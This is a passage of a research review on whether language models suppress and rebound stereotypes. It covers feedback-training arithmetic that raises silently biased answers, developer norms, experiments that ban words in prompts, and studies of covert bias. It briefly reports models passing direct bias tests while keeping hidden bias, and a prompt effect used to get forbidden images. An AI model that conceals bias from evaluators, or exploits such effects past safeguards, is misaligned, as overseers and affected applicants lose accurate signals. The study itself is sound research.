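If a model copied an effect from human writing rather than learning it through feedback training, the effect should already appear in the base model. It should get stronger when the prompt describes a human speaker and weaker when the prompt describes a piece of software. It should also match what people write more closely than what they do. Complaints about being told what to think are easy to find in text, but few people write "I avoided mentioning his race", so text records strategic silence only indirectly. If a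 model mentioned race less as its developers increased the reward for silence, copying alone couldn't explain the change.

The two routes can also combine. A base model might learn from human text both to discuss race openly and to avoid it, and feedback training might then reward avoidance, making it more frequent.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics think it is misleading to describe models in psychological language. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022) that writers should be careful with words such as "knows" and "believes". If someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, it computes which words would probably follow that question in human writing, which is different from consulting a belief. By the same reasoning, a model that leaves out an applicant's race isn't being tactful or afraid.

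The psychologist Tomer Ullman raised a more practical problem in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, passed a standard test in which someone reads a false label on a closed bag and so expects the wrong contents. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person would believe the label. Models have become far more capable since then, but the example shows that a test can measure one thing in people and another in a model, even when both give the right answer.

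Tests of racial bias in language models can confuse race with color. In the race version of the Implicit Association Test, people sort photographs of faces, which can't be mistaken for colors. Sun and colleagues gave their models the words "black" and "white", which can refer to race or color. If a model links "black" with something negative, the link might come from writing about Black people or from phrases such as "a black mood".

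They also compare their models to people who avoid talking about race. Those people usually notice race and choose not to mention it, and readers of the colorblind text in the German memory experiment still sorted men by ethnicity. How such people behave is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do if it doesn't represent race at all. The models that Arnold and colleagues tested are closer to these people, because the prompt stated the person's race.

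These objections rule out some comparisons but not the predictions in the table, which are about behavior and its causes and don't assume that a model has feelings. Some of the resemblance between models and people may also be deliberate. Askell and Carlsmith write that encouraging certain human-like qualities in Claude may be desirable, so a finding that doesn't apply to one generation of models could apply to the next. Researchers can also run tests on models that they can't run on people, such as comparing the same model before and after it learned a norm, or asking it the same question a thousand times with no memory of the earlier answers.

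### What feedback training does to silent bias

Feedback training can produce a result that looks like rebound through arithmetic alone. In a common version of it, developers adjust the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model they started with. For a given request, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the new model's responses *y*:

*r*(*y*) − β log(new(*y*)/old(*y*))

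Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for a response, old(*y*) is its probability under the old model and new(*y*) is its probability under the new one. The second term penalizes making a response more likely than before. The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a high β keeps the new model close to the old one.

At the best solution, the quantity must be the same for every response. If one response had a higher value than another, the model could do better by giving it more often. Setting the quantity equal to a constant and rearranging gives the solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues use in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

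new(*y*) = old(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an earlier model's answers about job applicants can be fair or biased, and can mention race or not, which makes four kinds of answer. Let β be 1, and suppose raters take 2 points off every answer that mentions race. The shares of those answers are multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the other shares are left unchanged. Biased answers that mention race go from 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.135 = 0.041, while biased answers that don't mention it stay at 0.20. The four numbers then add up to 0.568, and dividing each by this total gives the second column of percentages in the table. The other columns show the results if raters instead take 2 points off all biased answers, or only off biased answers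 that mention race.

| Answer | Earlier model | Penalty for mentioning race | Penalty for all bias | Penalty for open bias only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, silent | 30% | 53% | 53% | 41% |
| Fair, mentions race | 20% | 5% | 35% | 27% |
| Biased, silent | 20% | 35% | 5% | 27% |
| Biased, mentions race | 30% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| **All biased answers** | **50%** | **42%** | **12%** | **32%** |

Penalizing any mention of race cuts openly biased answers from 30 percent to 7 percent, but silently biased answers rise from 20 percent to 35 percent. Anyone who counted only the openly biased answers would think the training had been a great success. Silent answers of every kind become more common because training makes answers that mention race rarer. This happens without a monitor keeping the bias active and without any rebound.

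The same penalty applied to bias itself cuts biased answers from 50 percent to 12 percent, but raters can apply it only if they can recognize bias in an answer that never mentions race. The last column shows the result when raters notice only open bias. They do better than raters who punish every mention of race, because they don't penalize fair answers that mention it, but biased answers that never mention race still become more common.

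A larger penalty for mentioning race wouldn't solve the problem. Of the earlier model's answers that didn't mention race, 40 percent were biased. The penalty treats all such answers alike, so that share stays the same after training. Even if training eliminated every mention of race, 40 percent of all answers would be biased.

In this example the penalty reduces overall bias from 50 percent to 42 percent, but only because the answers that mentioned race were biased more often than those that didn't. If 40 percent of the answers that mentioned race were biased and 60 percent of the others were, the same penalty would raise overall bias from 50 percent to 58 percent. A safeguard that works only when race is explicit would make bias more common in the answers that don't mention race.

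The formula also helps distinguish reweighting from something more like human rebound. Reweighting raises the number of silently biased answers but leaves the biased share of silent answers unchanged, so under the formula, reweighting alone can't explain a rise in that share after training. The test isn't conclusive, because actual training only approximates the formula. The model also uses the same internal numbers for every request, so training on one kind of question can change its answers to others in ways the formula doesn't capture.

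### What the written norms ask for

Developers' written norms affect which of these penalties a model receives. The main sets of norms now in use combine parts of the colorblind and multicultural norms, and most leave hard cases to judgment.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. This gives some support to rewarding fairness over silence about ethnicity. A hospital that asks a model to ignore ethnicity presumably wants fair hiring, and a biased answer that doesn't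 mention ethnicity only appears to follow that instruction.

The new version also has a section on following social norms, which could have the opposite effect. A model that adapts to local norms might stop talking about race wherever people consider the subject rude, as many students in Hawai‘i did after watching one player avoid mentioning it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that in many of the new examples, several principles would support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older example about grading Mike's and Maria's proofs has the same flaw.

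The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier contains firmer rules about groups. Users can't override its ban on content that demeans people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. In one example, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that includes "No white people". The assistant should write the advertisement without the exclusion. When another user asks for "No parents", it should comply. The racial rule protects the majority as well as minorities, which fits both the colorblind norm and meritocracy. The assistant must also refuse to write political messages designed to manipulate a particular demographic group, such as a letter to change the views of 32-year-old Black men on abortion. That rule limits how a model may use differences between groups, even when the model insults no one.

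Anthropic's constitution has fewer fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith list values that Claude should weigh when they conflict, including "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "Protection of vulnerable groups". The first is closer to meritocracy, and the second requires Claude to notice which groups are vulnerable. They don't rank these values, and none of the absolute prohibitions concerns discrimination. On political and social topics, they want Claude to be even-handed and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones.

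Other passages discourage strategic silence. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and they consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. They also want the reasoning Claude shows to match the reasoning behind its answer. A model that met all three requirements couldn't satisfy a fairness rule by refusing to assess Black applicants or by not mentioning race when its judgment depended on it.

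Earlier principles were closer to the comparisons that raters make. A judge applying one principle from Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) must choose the response that most respects equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. If neither response mentions race, the judge may be unable to tell which came from a biased assessment.

The US government sets norms for models through its purchasing. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking models give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Neutral models don't slant answers toward doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts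 the judgments or can readily see them.

The order opposes discrimination by race or sex, which brings it close to the colorblind norm. But it also opposes suppressing facts about race and sex, so it doesn't require silence about them. A developer that trained a model to value group differences by default could have trouble selling it to an agency, but a user could still ask the same model to write from a multicultural point of view.

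None of these documents shows how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to Constantin, and is testing new ways to train them on its values. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. It extracted individual rules from the published documents, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developers' own models to judge the answers. Behavior did not always match the rules. Judging answers one at a time can also miss bias in how a model treats different groups, as human ratings can, because an answer that doesn't reveal its bias can look acceptable. To detect that bias, an auditor has to submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's group, and compare the results.

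## Does a model told to avoid an idea come back to it?

Researchers have adapted the white bear experiment to language models by banning an idea in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it anyway. A ban usually makes the model mention the idea less, but the idea remains more active inside the model than if the prompt had not named it. Several papers call this a white bear effect. Whether the term fits depends on what the researchers compare the result with.

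The comparison with Wegner's experiment goes back at least to *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024), a paper on image generators. It showed that people could use the effect to get images that a generator's policies forbid.

### Bans in the prompt and norms in the weights

A ban in a prompt, such as "Do not mention ethnicity", names the forbidden idea and applies only to that conversation. The same is true of the instructions that a business places at the start of every conversation.

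A norm learned in training applies to every conversation and doesn't have to be stated in the prompt, so its wording can't cue the idea of ethnicity. A user also can't lift the norm to see what happens, as Wegner did when he told students to start thinking about the bear. For both reasons, experiments on bans in prompts are weak evidence about trained norms.

### Is a forbidden word more likely right after the ban?

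Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine openly available models 5,000 prompts built from a template. Each prompt names a topic, forbids a word and continues with distracting text. For example, one asks for a piece about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep" and continues with text about cows and pigs. The distracting text was 0 to 1,024 tokens long and consisted of material related to the topic, grammatical filler with little meaning, or a repetition of what the prompt had already covered.

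The researchers measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next, without having the models write anything. Their baseline was the probability after the longest 5 percent of distractors, where they assumed the ban had worn off. They report the difference from this baseline in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the probability. If "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the longest distractors and 8 in 1,000 right after the ban, the difference is three bits. The table gives the average difference over all distractor lengths, with any drop below the baseline counted as zero.

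| Model | Related text | Filler | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

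In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a difference of 2.83 bits means that the forbidden word was typically about seven times as likely as it was after the longest distractors. Mann and colleagues conclude that related text strengthens the effect and repetition weakens it. These are tendencies, since related text had the largest effect in only five of the nine models and repetition had the smallest in only six.

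They also conclude that longer distractors strengthen the effect, but their figures mostly show the opposite. In nearly every case, the effect had fallen by half before distractor length reached the 25th percentile. The effect also has to shrink to about zero at the longest distractors, because those are the baseline.

An effect that is strongest right after the ban and then fades has a simpler explanation. Language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared, and the ban itself contains the word "sheep". The prompt "Do mention sheep" might produce the same spike. Mann and colleagues describe a second comparison, with prompts that omit the ban, but give no figures. Those prompts apparently omit the forbidden word too, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word.

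Five of the nine models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia, Bloom, OPT and GPT-NeoX) are also base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. They continue "Do not mention sheep" like any other text. Among the models trained to follow instructions, GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no effect, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B did show one.

Mann and colleagues looked for the cause by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Typically, 15 to 20 heads produced at least 80 percent of the effect. Knowing which heads are involved could help developers weaken the effect, but it doesn't show whether the ban itself is responsible. A head that makes "sheep" more likely after a ban might do the same after any mention of sheep.

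### Reading a forbidden concept from inside a model

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, examined the models' internal activity as well as their answers. They tested mainly Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts from 17 categories such as weapons, religion and self-harm. Each request came in five versions. For example, a request to describe an arctic environment could stand alone, ask for a white bear, forbid mention of a white bear, forbid mention of "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or forbid mention of something unrelated, such as flowers.

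A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes for each concept on sentences that contained it and similar sentences that didn't. The probes classified about 80 percent of new sentences correctly.

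The table shows the average scores in Llama-3.1-8B. A higher score means that the concept is easier to read from the model's activity.

| Where the probe looked | Never named | Model asked to include it | Model told not to mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 3 | .389 | .366 | .667 |
| Average of all tokens, layer 1 | .160 | .761 | .792 |
| Tokens naming the concept, input to the first layer | .219 | .802 | .802 |
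| Tokens naming the concept, layer 16 | .260 | .895 | .829 |
| Tokens naming the concept, layer 32 | .258 | .870 | .846 |

The forbidden concept stayed readable throughout. At the last token, the largest difference between the ban and prompts that never named the concept was .278, at layer 3. The ban also scored far higher there than the request to include the concept, the only large difference in favor of a true white bear effect. Word order probably explains this result, since "Do not mention white bear" ends on the concept and "Include white bear in the description" does not. The request even scored slightly below prompts that never named the concept at this position, so the score can hardly reflect how active the concept was across the whole prompt.

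Much of the effect is trivial, because the concept is readable from its name in the prompt. The row for the input to the first layer shows this. The model has only looked up the numbers that stand for each token, and the ban already scores .583 above prompts that never name the concept. After all 32 layers, the gap is .588.

The prompt banning a described mammal was meant to deal with this problem by never using the words "white bear". Averaged over all layers and tokens, this prompt scored .553 in Llama, compared with .138 for prompts without the concept and .772 for requests to include it. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. But describing a concept brings it to mind much as naming it does, so the prompt still mentions the white bear.

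A concept that can be read from a model's activity also may not affect what the model writes. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), probes detected stereotyped activity with 73 percent accuracy in GPT-2 and 80 percent in Llama 3.2, but removing single neurons reduced the likelihood of stereotyped text by at most 0.03 percent. That is a weak test, because the information is probably spread over many neurons. But to show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes, which Ramnauth and Scassellati leave to future work.

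They did measure whether forbidden concepts influenced the answers. The similarity scores in this table measure how close an answer's meaning is to the forbidden concept.

| Version of the request | Answers naming the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept never named | 10.0% | .275 |
| Model asked to include it | 48.3% | .395 |
| Model told not to mention it | 0% | .284 |
| Model told not to mention something described | 0% | .282 |
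| Model told not to mention something unrelated | 12.3% | .299 |

With matched requests, answers written under a ban on a concept were .012 closer to that concept than answers to prompts that never named it, about a tenth of the effect of asking for it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care. But answers written under the ban were .0115 *further* from the forbidden concept than answers written under an unrelated ban. Both differences are statistically significant, so the same answers count as leakage or as successful avoidance, depending on the comparison.

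The 0 percent figure may be too low, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that broke the ban. Only 375 of the 408 answers written under the direct ban remain in this analysis. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate is about 8 percent, close to the 10 percent for prompts with no ban.

### Which comparison is the right one?

These two papers used different measurements and comparisons, which may be why they seem to disagree. Mann and colleagues, who report that a ban makes a word more likely, measured the next word, often immediately after the ban, and compared it with the same kind of prompt much later. Ramnauth and Scassellati, who report that models avoid the word, also examined finished answers and compared the ban with several other prompts. They found that a concept was most readable when the prompt asked for it, somewhat less when the prompt banned it,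 and far less when the prompt didn't mention it. They conclude that this isn't a general rebound in Wegner's sense, which would require a banned concept to be more active than one mentioned without a ban.

Suppose the hospital has a model assess the same application 1,000 times. If the prompt doesn't mention ethnicity, 20 of the assessments mention it. If the prompt notes that the form has a box for ethnicity, 300 do. If the prompt forbids any mention of ethnicity, 60 do. The ban triples the number of mentions compared with leaving ethnicity out of the prompt, but cuts it by four fifths compared with the neutral remark about the form.

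Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different questions. A manager deciding whether to add the ban should compare it with saying nothing, because that is her alternative. A psychologist testing whether suppression itself keeps a thought active has to compare the ban with a neutral mention of the thought.

Telling a model not to use a word seems to work fairly well when the word is likely to come up anyway. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which players describe a word without using five related words. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, only 25 to 34 percent of descriptions avoided them. When it did, Gemma-3-4B followed the rules in 91 percent of descriptions and GPT-OSS-20B in 97 percent.

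GPT-OSS-20B's figure fell to 72 percent when it couldn't reason before answering, which resembles the effect of mental load on people. Still, 72 percent is far above the model's 25 percent without a list, so the ban became less effective but didn't backfire.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found more cases of backfiring in Qwen2.5-7B. Rana gave the model 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and allowed only a one-word answer. Rana compared the probability of the natural answer with and without a ban on it. The ban raised that probability in about 16 percent of all prompts. The share was 27 percent among prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and 13 percent among the others.

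Most of the failures happened instead because the answer was already very probable and the ban didn't reduce its probability enough. When the answer had been unlikely before the ban, the model broke the ban in only 5 percent of samples, but in those failures naming the word had typically made it more probable. A manager who forbids any mention of ethnicity is therefore most likely to cause a mention if the application gave the model little reason to bring it up. Rana's task is also unusually hard, because a model that may give only one word has no good way to name the capital of France without saying "Paris".

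Rana's paper also shows why baselines matter. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so this pattern alone doesn't explain the failures.

### Tests on larger models

Most of these models are small by the standards of 2026. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3 to Opus 4.1. Each model copied out a sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" while doing so. In every model, the word was more active under "think" than under "don't think". In most of them, it was still more active under "don't think" than words the prompt hadn't mentioned.

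In newer models such as Opus 4.1, this activity faded to the level of unmentioned words by the final layer, where the model selects its next token. It didn't fade this far in the Claude 3 models, so a forbidden word was more likely to appear in the text. Switching between positive and negative wording made much less difference in prompts that only mention the word, such as "There is no such thing as aquariums", so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to the word "don't".

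*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Gemma-3-27B, which can also process images. The model wrote a fixed sentence about a photograph and was told either to imagine something or not to think about it. In the later layers, 95 to 99 percent of 150 concepts were more active when the model was told to imagine them. Both experiments show that a ban produces less activity than an order to think about something, but neither reports whether it produces more than a neutral mention does. That comparison is needed to detect a monitor like the one in Wegner's theory.

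Telling models not to do something also reduces the behavior without ending it. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to give only an answer, with no visible reasoning. On open-ended questions, the share of responses containing only an answer rose from almost none to about 40 percent across five models.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for something like a monitor. Developers who have questions and good answers sometimes ask a model to write the reasoning that connects them, then train another model on that reasoning. The risk is that the first model works backward from the answer. A common remedy is to tell it not to reveal the answer until the end. The answer is in the prompt with or without this instruction, so comparing the two cases separates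 the effect of the instruction from the effect of mentioning the answer.

The instruction slightly reduced how often words from the answer appeared in the reasoning, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a scaled score. But another score, which measures how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word, rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues argue that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, as Wegner's theory would predict.

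Other explanations are possible. The model had to give the answer at the end, so it had a reason to keep track of the answer with or without the ban. The score may also rise because reasoning that hints at an unnamed answer is hard to predict without seeing that answer. Giving the model something else to follow worked better, as with Wegner's red Volkswagen. When the model first outlined abstract steps, such as "plan" and "evaluate", and then followed them, the score fell to 33.3.

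Peng and colleagues also show how a ban in one model's prompt can affect another model's weights. They trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning that a larger model had written under a harsher version of the ban, so Qwen3-8B learned from the larger model's writing rather than from the ban itself. It scored 33.0 on a test of long conversations, compared with 38.2 when trained on reasoning written without a ban. On a test of open-ended requests, it scored 52.8, compared with 50.8 without the ban.

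### A fair test with a stereotype

None of these experiments measures rebound as psychologists define it, because none lifts a ban on an idea and then compares the result with the effect of a neutral mention. Three studies of prompts against stereotyping don't measure it either, because they tested for bias while the instruction still applied. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a prompt told models to base their answers "only on content, not on dialect or stereotypes", which worked better for some models than others. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found no prompting method that consistently stopped a model's existing bias from affecting its answers. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts often reduce measured bias by making models evasive.

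A fair test could use two conversations about job applicants. In one, the manager writes "Do not mention ethnicity". In the other, she writes a sentence of the same length that names ethnicity just as often, such as "The form records ethnicity". The model assesses an applicant named Hernández in both. The manager then adds an identical line, asking the model to write about the next applicant as it normally would, and pastes in a second application. If the second assessment is more stereotyped after the ban than after the remark, that is rebound. If the first assessment is already more stereotyped after the ban, that is immediate enhancement. A third conversation that never names ethnicity would show how much naming it contributes by itself.

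The line that ends the ban shouldn't name ethnicity, because the model could take "You may now mention ethnicity" as a hint that the manager wants it to. A first assessment written without a ban will probably mention ethnicity more often, and those mentions could carry over into the second assessment and hide a rebound. Researchers can avoid this by inserting the same prewritten assessment of Hernández into both conversations before the model continues. The ban can still affect how the model processes the inserted assessment, because a model computes the same activity for a given text whether it wrote the text or somebody inserted it. This method wouldn't work with people, who have to do the suppressing themselves.

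## Does feedback training remove stereotypes or only hide them?

Feedback training changes how a model answers direct questions about groups much more than it changes the associations that appear in indirect tests. In the best-known comparison, on Meta's Llama 3, indirect bias grew after training, but studies using other tests found little change. Because feedback training alters a model's weights, it is more like a norm that a person has learned than a ban in a prompt is.

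### Models that pass direct tests

Early evidence came from a study of dialect, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its standard English equivalent. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to various descriptions of the two writers.

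The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". American students had chosen the same three adjectives to describe African Americans in surveys in 1933 and 1951. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty more often for hypothetical murderers who used it. When the prompts named African Americans, the models' associations were much more favorable. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models in the study trained on human feedback, the strongest stereotypes were all positive when the prompt named African Americans and all negative when it only included text in the dialect.

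Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hides racism on the surface and leaves it intact underneath. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ from the older models in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. RoBERTa and T5 had no feedback training, yet their associations were also more favorable to African Americans, and less favorable to speakers of African American English, than those of people in any of the surveys. Something other than feedback must therefore cause at least part of the gap between the models' overt and covert stereotypes.

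In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test for models that answer in text. The model is given a shuffled list of words and told to write one of two labels after each. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "boy" after five of seven science subjects and "girl" after five of seven arts subjects. The score is the share of science subjects labeled "boy" plus the share of arts subjects labeled "girl", minus 1, so here it is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means every label fits the stereotype, and 0 means no association.

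GPT-4 did well on direct tests. In 98 percent of cases where a question gave too little information to single out a member of one group, it answered that the information was insufficient. But when it had to label 16 words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight unpleasant words "black" and all eight pleasant words "white". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found associations matching 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

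The two exceptions were Hispanic and Asian names. Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write profiles of two candidates and recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend people with Hispanic names for the secretarial post. The word test can therefore miss bias that matters in hiring, and a hospital that relied on it might conclude that the model would treat Rosa Hernández fairly.

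The two tests agree to some extent. In GPT-4, each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in response to the same prompt, so its decisions may have followed the labels it had just written. It was also less biased when it judged one candidate at a time than when it had to choose between two.

The models refused about 20 percent of the decision questions but none of the word lists. Feedback training seems to have made them careful with requests that look sensitive, and the word lists don't look sensitive. Bai and colleagues tested no base models, though, so their results don't show whether training weakened the associations, strengthened them or left them unchanged.

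### Llama 3 before and after training

Sun and colleagues made that comparison, using the base Llama 3 70B and the version Meta then trained as an assistant. Their 9,232 prompts came in matched pairs. In an indirect prompt, the model might have to assign "black" and "white" to "walkman" and "grenade", using each word once. In the matching direct prompt, it had to say how far it agreed that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives.

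An unbiased model should never agree with the statements in the direct prompts, and it should pair "black" with the negative word in half of its answers to the indirect prompts. Training reduced biased answers to the direct prompts from 49.6 percent to 8.1 percent, but biased answers to the indirect prompts rose from 64.1 percent to 91.4 percent. Meta's later training includes more than feedback, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole process.

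As mentioned earlier, Sun and colleagues think the trained model didn't activate its safeguards because it read "black" and "white" as colors. To test this, they used activation patching, in which researchers copy a model's internal activity from one run into another and see what changes. They did this in Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, in three steps:

1. They ran the model on a word-pairing prompt and saved its activity at the word "black" or "white".
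2. They ran it on a second prompt, which asked whether "something" referred to race or color, and replaced the activity at "something" with the saved activity.
3. They measured how much this changed the probabilities of the answers "race" and "color".

The race-blind score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the model's layers. If "color" became 12 percentage points more likely and "race" 7 points less likely, the score would be 0.12 − (−0.07) = 0.19. A negative score means that the probabilities shifted toward "race" relative to "color".

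| Words in the original prompt | Base model, word pairing | Trained model, word pairing | Trained model, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 | 0.005 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 | 0.096 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 | −0.334 |

The base model leaned very slightly toward race in every case. In word-pairing prompts, the trained model treated "black" and "white" almost exactly as it did when told to consider them purely as colors. Training had changed how the model interpreted an ambiguous word, but the model could still represent race, since names made it lean strongly toward race.

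In a second method, the models described this activity in their own words. The trained model gave 74 percent fewer descriptions involving race than the base model on word-pairing prompts, and 60 percent fewer on direct questions. The drop on direct questions is hard to reconcile with the safeguard explanation, because training had reduced the 70B model's bias on those questions. But direct questions still produced about twice as many racial descriptions as word pairing did, which may have been enough to activate a safeguard.

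### Making the model notice race

If the model is biased because it doesn't represent race, making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues first took the 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model was pairing words. This reduced biased answers from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The insertion worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18.

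They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous "black" or "white" referred to race. This reduced the share of biased answers on the word-pairing prompts from 97.3 percent to 42.4 percent. Bias on direct questions also fell, from 61.1 percent to 11.5 percent when they adjusted only the early layers and to 0.5 percent when they adjusted all of them.

The model also became worse at following instructions. Before fine-tuning, it failed to give a clear answer in 0.7 percent of responses. This rose to 3.7 percent when the researchers adjusted the early layers and 16.8 percent when they adjusted all layers. Some of these responses made positive remarks about the subject without choosing an option, even when the prompt contained enough information to choose. A model can't give a biased answer to a question it doesn't answer, so these responses may explain part of the improvement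 on direct questions.

The fine-tuning examples also taught more than the meaning of two words. In one, the question is whether "white and black" get the same consideration in the workplace, and the target answer attributes differences in treatment to "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". The model could have learned to associate these words with discrimination. Training on neutral statements about race would help separate the two explanations. Inserting activity is a cleaner test because it teaches the model nothing about discrimination, and it produced slightly less than half the reduction that fine-tuning did.

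The 8B model is also an odd choice for testing the safeguard. Before fine-tuning, its bias on direct questions was 61.1 percent, compared with 8.1 percent in the 70B model, so it lacked the contrast between direct and indirect answers that Sun and colleagues wanted to explain. Their theory is compatible with this, because the 8B model's race-blind score on direct questions was close to zero. It may not have interpreted "black" and "white" clearly enough as races to activate a safeguard even on direct questions. Patching the 70B model in the same way would be a better test.

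### Race or color?

A model that links "black" with something negative may be responding to the color rather than to race. When instructed to treat the words purely as colors, the trained 70B model still gave answers that counted as biased 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as without that instruction. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever its cause. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but an answer that counts as biased under it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black applicant worse.

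Names are less ambiguous, and the result reversed when the test used them. The trained model gave the negative word to a Black name in only 38.5 percent of answers, where 50 percent would be neutral, so it more often paired a White name with a weapon or a word for guilt. This test was also indirect, so the model doesn't simply show bias against Black people whenever the question is indirect. A safeguard that overcorrects could explain the result. Another possible explanation is that the original association was always about color, and that training made the model less likely to criticize Black people.

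Ambiguous words can't explain all word-pairing bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) uses the labels "transgender" and "cisgender" in a version of the test, and neither names a color. Seven models, including Llama 3 70B, showed no bias when asked directly but usually paired "transgender" with negative words, in both English and Spanish. Bai and colleagues found that all eight models they tested associated science with boys or men.

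These results support the claim that models can pass direct tests and still have biased associations. But the results count against race blindness as a general explanation, because the models gave biased answers even though "transgender" explicitly names the group. Sun and colleagues studied two ambiguous words in one family of models and warn against generalizing too far.

### When do models learn stereotypes?

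In a broader study, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed models from the beginning of training. They examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They measured bias mostly with sentence pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length.

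The table gives scores for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 1,677 such pairs. Pretraining is the main stage of learning from text, and mid-training continues that learning on different data.

| Stage | All pairs | Race | Gender | Nationality | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 38.4 | 28.0 |
| 1 percent of the way through pretraining | 55.6 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 |
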